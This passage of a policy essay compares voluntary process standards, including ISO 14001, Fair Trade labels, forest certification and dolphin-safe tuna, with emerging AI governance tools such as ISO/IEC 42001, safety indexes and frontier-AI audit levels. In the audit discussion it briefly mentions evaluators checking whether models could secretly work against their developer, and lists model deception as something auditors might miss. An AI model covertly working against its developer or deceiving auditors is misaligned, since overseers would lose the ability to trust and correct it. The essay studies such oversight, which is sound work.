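Companies can also certify one another's production methods without any government taking part. The best-known scheme of this kind is ISO 14001, an environmental standard launched in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based body of national standards institutes. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's procedures but no level of performance for its products. By the end of 2009 more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries held a certificate, although no country required exporters to have one. The theory of trading up gave little reason to expect a voluntary process standard to spread around the world.

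### What an ISO 14001 certificate attests

According to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013), a factory seeking ISO 14001 certification must write an environmental policy that senior managers approve, set itself measurable targets, put a top manager in charge of meeting them, train its staff and review its progress. It must also document all of this. An outside auditor checks the system before the factory gets its certificate and every year afterwards.

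A factory certified to ISO 14001 chooses its own environmental targets, so the certificate does not guarantee any particular level of pollution. Two steel mills can both be certified even if one emits twice as much dust as the other. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) describes other ISO standards for measuring environmental performance, for green labels and for assessing a product's effects over its whole life. A factory can be certified to ISO 14001 without using them.

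Even ISO 14001's requirement to obey the law is weaker than it sounds. Berliner and Prakash write that the standard obliges firms to comply with domestic law whether or not the authorities enforce it. But according to Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a firm only has to commit to better compliance, with its management system as evidence of that commitment, and does not have to show that its record improved. Firms with poor records may join, and there seems to be no mechanism for punishing members that fall short.

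### Certificates follow exports and investment

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski have produced much of the research on how ISO 14001 spread. Prakash also worked on the labour-rights studies described earlier. Prakash and Potoski's 2006 paper, *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had adopted it.

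A year later, Prakash and Potoski (2007) reported a similar pattern for foreign investment in *Investing Up*, using data on 98 countries, 74 of them developing, from 1996 to 2002. Countries with more foreign investment had more certificates only when the investors came from countries where certification was already common. The total amount of investment made no difference. They point out that investment can therefore also keep corporate practices different across countries, since investors from places with few certificates do not encourage firms in the host country to adopt the standard.

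Berliner and Prakash extended the data to 129 countries and the years 1997 to 2009. Their measure of pressure from export markets works like the "trade context" in the labour-rights study, with the number of certified facilities in place of a rights score. They built the same measure for investors' home countries. Both kinds of pressure raised the number of certificates only in countries with high corruption, which Berliner and Prakash use as a sign of weak environmental enforcement. In countries with little corruption, the links were absent or negative.

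Their explanation is that foreign buyers judge a factory partly by its country's reputation. A clean factory in a country known for bribing inspectors looks the same to them as a dirty one, so it can gain from a certificate. A clean factory in a well-governed country gains less, because its buyers already trust the local regulator. China fits this account. In 1997 Japan had the most certified facilities, with 713, and 52 of the countries in the sample had none. By 2007 China led with 55,316, and only three countries had none.

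In one respect this is better evidence than the labour-rights study, which mostly compared countries with each other. Berliner and Prakash included a separate constant for each country, so fixed differences such as geography or national culture cannot produce their result. On the other hand, their main measure counts certificates without adjusting for the size of the economy, so selling more to any very large country with many certified factories raises it. (They also estimated a version relative to GDP.)

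The main contrary finding comes from Delmas and Montiel (2008), which found no significant effect of trade on certification among chemical firms in 113 countries between 2000 and 2003. Firms were more likely to seek certification where businesses had experience with voluntary standards, where the government was committed to such standards and where international campaign groups were active. Four years is a short period, but the result suggests that the trade effect may come from particular industries. Studies that add up all the certificates in a country don't show whether every exporter responds to foreign customers or mainly those in industries such as car parts, where customers insist on certification.

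### Why a certificate can travel

Vogel's mechanism depends on a regulator or buyer who can tell compliant goods from non-compliant ones. A certificate substitutes for that test. For example, inspecting brake pads doesn't reveal the environmental procedures of the factory that made them, so a regulator or buyer can ask for the factory's certificate instead.

Certification is also much cheaper than sending inspectors. If a factory has ten foreign customers and each would have to spend $20,000 a year to inspect it, they would spend $200,000 in total, and the factory would have to host ten largely identical inspections. One audit at $50,000 could serve all ten customers. Berliner and Prakash cite actual costs of between $25,000 and over $100,000 per facility for setting up the system and having it audited.

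Potoski and Prakash describe ISO 14001 as a club whose members pay to join and in return share a good reputation that outsiders lack. The expense helps make that reputation valuable, because a firm with no interest in the environment may decide that certification isn't worth the paperwork. The reputation's value also depends on some firms staying out, since a certificate can't set a firm apart if every firm has one.

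Certification can spread through supply chains without a change in trade law, because the limits on import rules discussed in the previous section apply to governments, not private buyers. General Motors, Ford and BMW have required certificates from their overseas suppliers. Certified firms may also make demands of their own suppliers. Berliner and Prakash cite research finding that certified Japanese facilities were 50% more likely than others to require specific environmental practices of their suppliers.

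However, each certificate covers a particular facility or group of facilities, so a company with ten plants can certify only the two that supply foreign customers. It would then resemble the steelmaker that fitted filters to one furnace. The research counts certificates and doesn't measure how much production remained outside them.

### Whether certified factories behaved better

Testing whether certification changed conduct requires records that the certifiers did not write, such as compliance records under the US Clean Air Act. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 facilities regulated under the Act, of which 151 had joined ISO 14001 by December 2001. They measured how many months each facility was out of compliance in 2000 and 2001.

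Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and the rest 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. But the facilities that joined tended to be larger and to have had more inspections, and those with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those with perfect or terrible ones. Potoski and Prakash therefore used a two-step model that first estimates how likely each facility was to join, then estimates the effect of joining after adjusting for that likelihood and the facility's earlier record.

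The estimated effect is 7.7 percentage points, which the paper describes as about 25 fewer days out of compliance each year. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the true effect could plausibly be from 4 to 52 days. Nearly all the estimate comes from the adjustment, which implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, far more than the average for facilities that never joined.

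That is possible, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that a facility's past emissions affected its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the law mostly prescribes equipment and record-keeping and does not directly limit emissions, and they report that the result does not depend on it. The timing is also a problem, because some facilities may have been certified late in 2001, after most of the months over which their compliance was measured.

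Other studies of American facilities have broadly similar findings. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, analysed over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did, although they consider the standard's monitoring and sanctions weak. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might reduce toxic releases by large firms. These results come from a country with inspectors, fines and a public inventory of toxic emissions. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work as well if the law behind it were weaker, and in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) they found that its effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's regulation is.

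Foreign customers did most to spread the certificate in countries with weak enforcement, but the best evidence that it changed conduct comes from a country with fairly strong enforcement.

### Certification without changed practice

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with the standards. Firms complied more if their customers cared about compliance, checked on it and seemed likely to punish failures. A firm whose customers only wanted to see the certificate could change little about how it operated.

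The factory hires and pays the auditor who is supposed to prevent this. Berliner and Prakash mention anecdotal evidence that auditors rarely fail their clients, and a possible conflict of interest when the same company sells both advice and audits. Annual audits also give the factory time to update its paperwork before each visit. When researchers have graded certified facilities by how thoroughly they applied the standard, only the thorough ones had better environmental records than uncertified facilities.

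In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) systematically reviewed 94 articles, which they selected from 2,796 for relevance and rigour. The articles' findings contradict each other, partly because researchers measured different outcomes, including waste, legal compliance, company image and employees' commitment. Boiral and colleagues also think the literature is too optimistic. Studies tend to use similar methods and focus on a few countries that are not representative of where most certificates are held.

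So a certificate probably helps some firms that intend to improve, by making somebody responsible for problems that nobody had been watching. It does much less to make other firms improve. Measuring the spread of process standards by counting certificates can therefore overstate changes in practice, just as counting labour laws can.

### The same design applied to AI

In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It closely follows the structure of ISO 14001. An organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and decides how to treat them. It must also assess how those systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It then audits itself, has its managers review the results and corrects any problems.

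An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as the data used to build a system, testing, the reporting of employees' concerns and communication about incidents. The organisation can leave some out, and it draws up a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it has chosen and justifies the omissions. The auditor first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows its own system. A developer could therefore fail for ignoring its testing procedure, but the standard sets no minimum score for its model.

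The organisation also proposes the certificate's scope, meaning the activities and systems it covers. Amazon develops frontier models of its own, and the certificate that its cloud division announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers, an assistant for office work, and tools for reading documents and transcribing speech. A customer who sees "Amazon is certified" without checking the scope might assume that the certificate covers everything the company does with AI. The certificate for Bedrock concerns Amazon's management of that service and gives no assurance about how another company trained a model that Amazon offers there.

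Anthropic announced its accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft had announced certificates for AI products by the end of that year. Several frontier developers thus adopted the standard within about two years of its publication, though no law required them to. They all sell to large companies, which are used to asking suppliers for such certificates, so the pattern is consistent with what Prakash and Potoski found for ISO 14001. The group is far too small to test whether exports influenced adoption.

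The early ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were issued before there were specific rules for the bodies that issue them. Those rules came in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general requirements for certification bodies, including on what auditors need to know about AI. An auditor whose experience is in checking data-centre passwords may not be able to tell whether a test for biological weapons capability was any good. Better training would help, but auditors would still be judging the developer's system against aims that the developer had largely set.

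### Why Europe is writing another standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to write a separate standard for the quality-management duties in the EU's AI Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. They put a draft, prEN 18286, out for comment in late 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives and leaves it considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Act, by contrast, is a product law, and its quality-management duty is meant to ensure that each high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before and after it goes on sale. The relevant risks are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the provider's objectives. A company could therefore run an excellent management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a system that the Act forbids.

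Unlike ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the European standard therefore ties the procedure to a legal requirement for the product. But the legal duty it supports applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing between job applicants. The Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models, so the new standard will not fill the gap for frontier developers' own practices.

### What the certificate reaches at a frontier developer

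ISO/IEC 42001 is broad enough to touch most of the practices that earlier sections classed as production. Whether it constrains them is another matter.

| Practice | What an auditor could confirm | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer ran the tests it had planned and recorded the results | Which capabilities to test for, and which results should stop a release |
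| Weight security | The developer has assessed the risk of theft and applies the controls it chose | How skilled a thief those controls should withstand |
| Internal deployment | Staff follow the company's rules for using its models | Whether the scope includes internal use, and what a model may do there |

Capability tests are the most favourable case for certification. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for developers to test their systems and consider harm to society, so an auditor could reasonably ask a frontier developer why it had not considered biological weapons. If the developer wrote its safety framework into its management system, an outside auditor would also check each year that it followed the framework. This would have some value, because the public usually has only the developer's word for it. But the developer could loosen a threshold in the framework, record its reasons and keep the certificate.

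For weight security, most developers would look to ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for information security. It is also a management-system standard, so a certificate does not show whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service or only from an ordinary criminal. Internal deployment is the practice a developer could most easily exclude by narrowing a certificate's scope. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it, so a developer could include its internal models, but a customer buying access to a finished product has little reason to ask for that.

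The certificate is also less informative about a frontier developer than about a small factory. It works as a signal partly because careless firms would rather avoid the expense. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model in 2024 at $100 million. Even if certifying an AI management system cost $1 million, ten times the upper figure quoted above for a factory, that would be at most 1% of the training cost, so a careless developer could afford it as easily as a careful one.

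Researchers also could not easily repeat the American study to find out whether certified AI developers behave better. Potoski and Prakash could compare certified factories with others because regulators had recorded every facility's violations for years. No comparable public record exists of how often developers skip a planned test, leave weights poorly protected or let an internal model exceed its permissions. Until one does, the best protection against an empty certificate may be a customer who checks, the protection that Christmann and Taylor observed in China. A large customer could ask a developer for the scope of its certificate, its statement of applicability and the auditor's findings, and make the contract depend on the answers.

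## Labels for how a product was made, from fair trade to AI

A large company can ask a supplier for an auditor's findings before signing a contract, but a shopper choosing coffee has only the information on the packet. A label such as the Fair Trade mark adds a claim about how the product was made.

Shoppers can check the price of coffee before buying it and the taste after drinking it, but they can never check for themselves whether the growers got a fair price. Economists call this a credence quality. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, explains that a roaster that pays growers more can advertise the fact, but a rival that pays nothing extra can make the same claim. Buyers who can't tell the two apart won't reward the honest roaster, and its higher costs may drive it out of business. A label from an independent body can prevent this by making the hidden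 quality as easy to see as the price.

A label for how a product was made works only if the rule is stated, buyers trust whoever checks it, enough of them care, and sellers are penalised for false claims. Fair Trade's rules include a minimum price for growers, a premium on top, contracts of at least a year and a ban on forced and child labour. The organisations behind the mark inspect farms, read contracts and trace the goods to the shop. They license the logo only to traders and retailers who meet the standards, and can withdraw it from those who cheat. It was less clear whether enough shoppers cared. In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for fair-trade coffee, but people tend to give pollsters answers that make them look good.

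### What shoppers did when the label appeared

Hainmueller and colleagues tested how a Fair Trade label affected actual purchases in 26 New England stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The stores already sold two fair-trade coffees from self-service bins but did little to advertise that they were fair trade. The researchers paired similar stores and chose at random which store in each pair would start with a Fair Trade label on the two bins. The other store used a label of the same size and colour that gave only the supplier's brand name, to account for the possibility that any new label would increase sales. After four weeks the stores swapped labels for another four.

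Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher when they carried the Fair Trade label. Part of the increase came from shoppers switching from coffees in neighbouring bins. Sales of a similar French roast without the label fell by about 9%. The rise in total bulk coffee sales was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second trial, all the stores displayed Fair Trade labels. Half of them at a time charged a dollar more per pound, with a sign linking the increase to fair trade. The more expensive coffee, a French roast, went from $11.99 to $12.99 and sold about as well as before. The cheaper blend went from $10.99 to $11.99 and lost about 30% of its sales. Some of its buyers may have switched to a Colombian coffee, the only one left at $10.99, although the estimate for that coffee is imprecise.

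The French roast result is imprecise too, and the data are compatible with a fall in sales of about 13%. But that would still be mild. When the chain changed the prices of unlabelled coffees, sales moved by about 4% for every 1% change in price, so an 8% increase would normally cost about a third of sales. (Those figures come from week-long discounts, when shoppers may stock up, so they probably exaggerate how many buyers an increase would drive away.)

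Many shoppers therefore preferred the labelled coffee at the same price, and some would pay more for it. A label can change what people buy even if few will pay a premium, provided the seller can absorb the cost. The chain had been absorbing it before the trial, when it priced its fair-trade coffees like the others.

### How much reaches the growers

When Hainmueller and colleagues wrote, the Fair Trade premium was 20 cents a pound. The scheme did not tie this premium to the store's price, so a shopper who paid the extra dollar could not assume that the growers received it. Fair Trade organisations estimated that growers' communities worldwide received $103 million in premiums in 2012, when the programme had 1.3 million farmers. That is about $80 a farmer and 1.6% of the previous year's retail sales of $6.6 billion. These figures leave out the value of the guaranteed minimum price, which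 matters most when the market price collapses.

Cooperatives often sell only part of their certified crop as fair trade because they can't find fair trade buyers for the rest. A hypothetical cooperative that grows 100,000 pounds and sells 30,000 with the 20-cent premium earns an extra $6,000, or 6 cents for each pound it grew, and has to pay for its certification out of that. If more cooperatives join and demand doesn't keep up, each one sells less of its crop at the premium.

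Hainmueller and colleagues reviewed the evidence that certification makes growers better off and found it thin. Some researchers had written case studies of certified farmers, which don't measure the effect on farmers in general. Others had surveyed certified and uncertified farmers without accounting for differences between them before certification. The trial shows that a label can influence what shoppers buy, but not whether the money changed conditions on farms.

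### Competing labels for timber

Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit. Campaigners then pressed retailers to stock FSC-certified wood, and in 1999 the American chain Home Depot promised to give preference to certified timber. The FSC's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, so timber companies can't write the rules alone, but producers who dislike a label's rules can start another label.

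Forest owners responded with their own schemes. The American forest industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European owners set up what is now called PEFC in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes, including the American one. The American scheme was clearly weaker at first, since it didn't require an outside audit, but it later added audits and separated from the trade association. Competition with the FSC probably helped cause those changes. The competing schemes also gave forest owners an easier way to satisfy any retailer that asked only for "certified" wood.

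PEFC now certifies a larger area of forest than the FSC. Most of the forest certified under either scheme is in Europe and North America, although alarm about tropical forests did much to start forest certification. A shopper who sees two green logos can't easily tell which scheme has stricter rules for foresters, so the quality of a label is itself a kind of credence quality.

### A voluntary label that sellers needed

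American law avoided this problem for tuna by restricting use of the claim. Since 1990, a federal act has set conditions for labeling canned tuna "dolphin safe", and it forbids any other wording or symbol that suggests the same thing unless the tuna meets them. In the eastern Pacific, the conditions rule out tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. The largest American canners announced in April 1990 that they would stop buying such tuna. According to research cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, tuna's share of sales rose substantially relative to other canned fish and meat after the label appeared that month.

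Mexico's fleet kept setting nets around dolphins, with observers on board to check that crews released them alive. Unlike the earlier import bans, the label law allowed Mexico to export this tuna to the United States, but the main canners and supermarkets wouldn't buy it. Mexico complained to the WTO in 2008. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that the label was a mandatory regulation even though sellers could leave it off, because the law left them no other way to make any claim about dolphin safety.

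The Appellate Body also found that the rules discriminated against Mexico because they required more proof about tuna from the eastern Pacific, where Mexico fished, than about tuna from other oceans, where nets also killed dolphins. The United States responded by tightening the checks on other fleets, while still denying the label to tuna caught by Mexico's method of setting nets around dolphins. Arbitrators allowed Mexico to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions in 2017, but the Appellate Body accepted the revised rules in 2018, after ten years of litigation.

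The label changed what American canners bought from fleets around the world, without an import ban and without most shoppers paying much attention to fishing methods. Mexico's fleet kept setting nets around dolphins. Dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific still fell from over 100,000 in 1986 to under 5,000 in 1993, partly because crews using this method learned to release the dolphins under an international programme with observers and limits on deaths. Those limits, which regulated outcomes, may have saved many of the dolphins that the label was meant to protect by regulating methods.

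### A mark for licensed training data

The closest AI counterpart to the Fair Trade mark is Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024. Newton-Rex, a composer, had resigned from Stability AI over its view that developers could train on copyrighted work without permission. Fairly Trained certifies models that generate text, music or images if their training data is licensed, owned by the developer or free of copyright.

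A developer applies to Fairly Trained with a written account of its training data and its rights to use that data. Fairly Trained reviews the account and can withdraw the mark if the account turns out to be false. It doesn't search the developer's computers, so it would struggle to catch a company that left out a dataset. The first nine holders were small companies, most of them in music. Large developers can't get the mark for models they trained on copyrighted web text without licences.

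The mark mainly benefits writers and musicians. But customers who use a certified model also face less risk of a copyright claim, so even wide adoption wouldn't prove that they were paying to benefit strangers.

### Grades for developers

Other organisations grade developers without being asked. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year to make companies' safety practices comparable and create "reputational pressure". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition. They used mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

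Three of the four companies that ignored the survey (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A customer can't tell whether such a grade mainly reflects poor practice or not answering the survey. Mistral, whose models customers can download and modify, objected in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the index doesn't suit its approach. eWeek suggested that companies consider the grades when choosing suppliers but warned that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs.

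SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the framework doesn't mention a principle to 100% if the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in October 2024 but had overtaken it by July 2025. DeepMind complained that the ratings leave out some of its safety work. The ratings could also overstate a company's safety work, because a company can raise its score by writing a better document.

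Both schemes have stated criteria and reviewers that the companies did not hire, which many labels lack. But the reviewers can't inspect how companies secure model weights or use models internally, so grades for these practices largely reflect what developers choose to disclose. Journalists report the grades widely, though there seems to be no public evidence that customers have changed supplier because of them.

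### Audits with a stated level of confidence

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants outsiders to see much more of what frontier AI developers do, through independent audits. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched it in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI describes itself as a think tank and expects accounting, testing and new specialist firms to do most of the auditing.

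*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months with one system, and limited internal information | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models, practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
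| AAL-2 | Months with several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and any decision | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

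AALs would suit process standards better than the grades do, because an audit would cover the whole company, including information security and internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could approve a well-guarded public product even though thieves could steal the weights from a poorly guarded research server. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced, and think AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need research.

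When they wrote, only a few very recent assessments had reached AAL-1. Developers have since offered more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

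OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will check whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

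Interviews, internal records and engagements of several months are features of AAL-2, but neither developer's arrangement amounts to a certificate at that level. There is also no agreed standard yet for developers to meet. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and with much less bargaining power than the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, adds that test results may be of little use in predicting a model's behaviour in other settings. Nobody can yet measure that behaviour, so even a trustworthy auditor can't issue a reliable label for it.

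### When developers can choose their certifier

Rival AI auditors could weaken the label, as rival timber schemes did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that volunteered for certification would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so they could benefit even if no customer cared about the certification. Ball wants the certifiers to compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

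Scholl rejects schemes of this kind in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't like one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies also had government approval. They risked losing business immediately if they rated honestly, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later.

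Scholl's objection is strong when the developer both chooses and pays the certifier. Brundage and colleagues would use standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and from AAL-3 upwards they would require someone other than the developer to pay. They also want a body to audit the auditors. Several of them work for organisations that might carry out audits or sell AI insurance, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise, but these safeguards would restrict the auditors.

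### Would AI customers pay for a safer developer?

No public field experiment seems to have tested whether people or companies will pay more for a model from a safer developer. A company that resells several developers' models could run one like the grocery chain's, showing some customers an audit badge and others a plain badge, then varying the price. Existing sales figures aren't enough to tell, because if the most careful developer also has the best model, customers may choose it without caring about safety.

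A customer who pays for a developer to secure its model weights is much like a fair-trade shopper, because nearly all the benefit goes to strangers, in this case people whom a thief might otherwise harm. A shopper may still enjoy having done some good, but companies need a reason they can defend in a budget. Brundage and colleagues offer two. An audit could help a customer show in court that it chose its supplier with reasonable care, and it could help insurers price the risk. Both reasons apply best to harm that a model does in the customer's own business. A hospital might well be sued over a model's bad advice, but probably not over an attack by someone who stole the weights from the developer.

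Differences in capability between models are a further obstacle. The coffee shoppers could choose among several similar coffees, most of them at the same price. But if a company's engineers rely on the only model that can do a certain task, the company can't leave the developer over how it secures its model weights without giving up that task.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of access a year and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Stronger weight security would cost it $200 million a year. On commercial grounds alone, this is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise lose at least $500 million in sales, or 5% of the total. The Fair Trade label moved sales by about 10%, so 5% isn't absurd. But customers who care can switch only if another model meets their needs. If half of them have such a model, those who care must account for 10% of sales for the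 developer to lose 5%. If only a tenth have one, they must account for 50%. A safety label is therefore likely to have the most influence where several models do the job about equally well, and the least where one developer is far ahead.

Weight security has one advantage over fair-trade coffee, because a developer can't protect a model from theft only for the customers who asked. If those customers make up 5% of sales and that is enough to pay for the protection, everybody else gets it too. The grocery chain, by contrast, could stock two certified coffees and leave the other five as they were.

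## Purchasing conditions set by companies and governments

A shopper can only choose among the products on the shelf, but a retailer that buys a fifth of a factory's output can tell the factory how to treat its workers, send auditors to check, and buy elsewhere if it dislikes what they find. An importing state often can't do this, because its officials need a foreign government's permission to inspect and trade law may require it to justify any rule about production. WTO agreements bind governments, so a private company that refuses to buy steel from highly polluting furnaces needs no exception from GATT. Its auditors can enter the mill because the mill agreed to that in the contract.

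Buyers normally set conditions only on what they buy, so the steelmaker could again satisfy its strictest customer with one clean furnace. Purchasing conditions affect more than the purchased product when they cover something a company does for its whole business, such as vetting staff or securing its network.

### What governments may ask as buyers

GATT's rule on equal treatment does not apply to goods that governments buy for their own use. A separate WTO treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, covers many of those purchases. It binds only the WTO members that have joined it, which include the United States, the EU and Japan but not China or India. It applies to purchases above a set value by the public bodies that each party has listed. Those bodies must treat suppliers from other parties at least as well as domestic ones.

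The WTO Agreement on Government Procurement permits process standards more readily than the TBT Agreement does. Its definition of a technical specification includes methods of production and lacks the disputed word "related", so a ministry can ask for electricity from wind farms, provided the specification does not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Conditions on who may bid are more tightly limited, because they must be essential to showing that the supplier can perform the contract. Massachusetts tested that limit in 1996 with a law that penalised bidders that did business in Burma, whatever they were selling to the state. The EU and Japan complained to the WTO, but the US Supreme Court struck the law down on other grounds in 2000, before any panel had ruled.

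European law makes a similar distinction. In 2012, the EU's highest court held that a Dutch province buying coffee for its vending machines could favour fair-trade coffee, but could not insist on a particular label or require bidders to be socially responsible businesses in general. By analogy, a ministry could probably require a developer to protect the model the ministry uses, but would have more trouble requiring care with models the developer never sells. For defence purchases, a government can invoke a security exception to these rules.

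### What compliance earned in over 2,000 factories

Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, tested whether buyers reward suppliers that meet their conditions. They used the records of a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for mostly North American and western European retailers. The agent's auditors spent a day or two in each factory and graded it from A to D on labour, environmental and legal standards. Distelhorst and Locke counted A and B as compliant. Their main data cover over 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012.

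In 2012 compliant factories received 64% more business than the others, but they were also larger and more punctual. The researchers therefore compared each factory with itself in different years. Achieving compliance was associated with an average rise of 4% in annual purchasing (95% interval 1% to 7%). When they allowed each factory its own trend over time, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to rule out zero.

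The 4% figure may understate the reward for most factories. The regression uses the logarithm of orders, and its coefficient of 0.143 would normally mean a rise of about 15%. The reported gain of $111,000 is about 15% of orders at a typical factory in the model, but 4% of the average, because a few very large factories pull the average up.

The effect came mainly from clothing, the only industry in which the estimate differed clearly from zero. Distelhorst and Locke link this to three decades of campaigns against sweatshops, which gave clothing retailers a reputation to protect. The explanation is plausible, but the estimates for toys, cookware and furniture are too imprecise to firmly establish that clothing differs from the other industries.

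Compliance is worth much more to a supplier if the extra 4% comes from a higher price than if it comes from selling more goods. A factory with $2.5 million in sales and a 2% profit margin earns $50,000 a year. If its customers respond to compliance by ordering 4% more, its sales rise by $100,000 and its profit by $2,000. If they pay 4% more for the same goods, the whole $100,000 is profit, before the cost of complying. Distelhorst and Locke had no data on prices and could not tell which had happened. They cite an estimate that paying garment workers in China and Vietnam a living wage would raise the price of each garment by 2% to 12%, so a 4% price premium might cover a living wage in some factories, but extra volume would not.

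Only 21% of the factories counted as compliant in 2012, and the agent's customers went on buying from the others. Distelhorst suggested in The Brown Daily Herald's *University study suggests compliance with labor standards benefits companies* (2018) that 4% may be too small a benefit. The study covers a single agent's customers, so some of the gain could be business that factories moved away from buyers who didn't care about compliance.

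An AI developer would gain more than the clothing factory from the same percentage rise in volume because it keeps much more of each extra dollar. The previous section's hypothetical developer had $10 billion in sales and kept 40 cents per dollar, so it would gain $160 million from a 4% rise in volume. That is 1.6% of sales, compared with 0.08% for the factory, but it is still less than the $200 million a year the developer would have to spend on stronger weight security.

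### How security reports became a condition of sale

Companies that rent computing power from a cloud provider hand over their own data, so it is in their interest to ask how the provider works. Most ask for a SOC 2 report, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced around 2011. The provider describes its system and safeguards, and an independent accountant tests them against the institute's criteria. The report must cover security, while confidentiality, privacy and two other topics are optional. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the safeguards on one date, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

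Unlike the management-system certificates described earlier, a SOC 2 report lists the tests and any failures, so a customer who reads it, usually under a confidentiality agreement, can judge whether the failures matter. The provider still chooses most of the safeguards. No general law requires the report, but large customers ask for it so often that young software companies commonly get one to win their first big contract.

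FedRAMP, the American government's programme for authorising cloud services, is stricter because the buyer sets the safeguards. Before 2011, each federal agency assessed providers itself. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor checks a service against a fixed list of safeguards, with more than 300 at the middle level, and other agencies can reuse the resulting authorisation. This spares providers repeated assessments, as a single certificate did for the factories Berliner and Prakash studied, but FedRAMP also sets a minimum standard.

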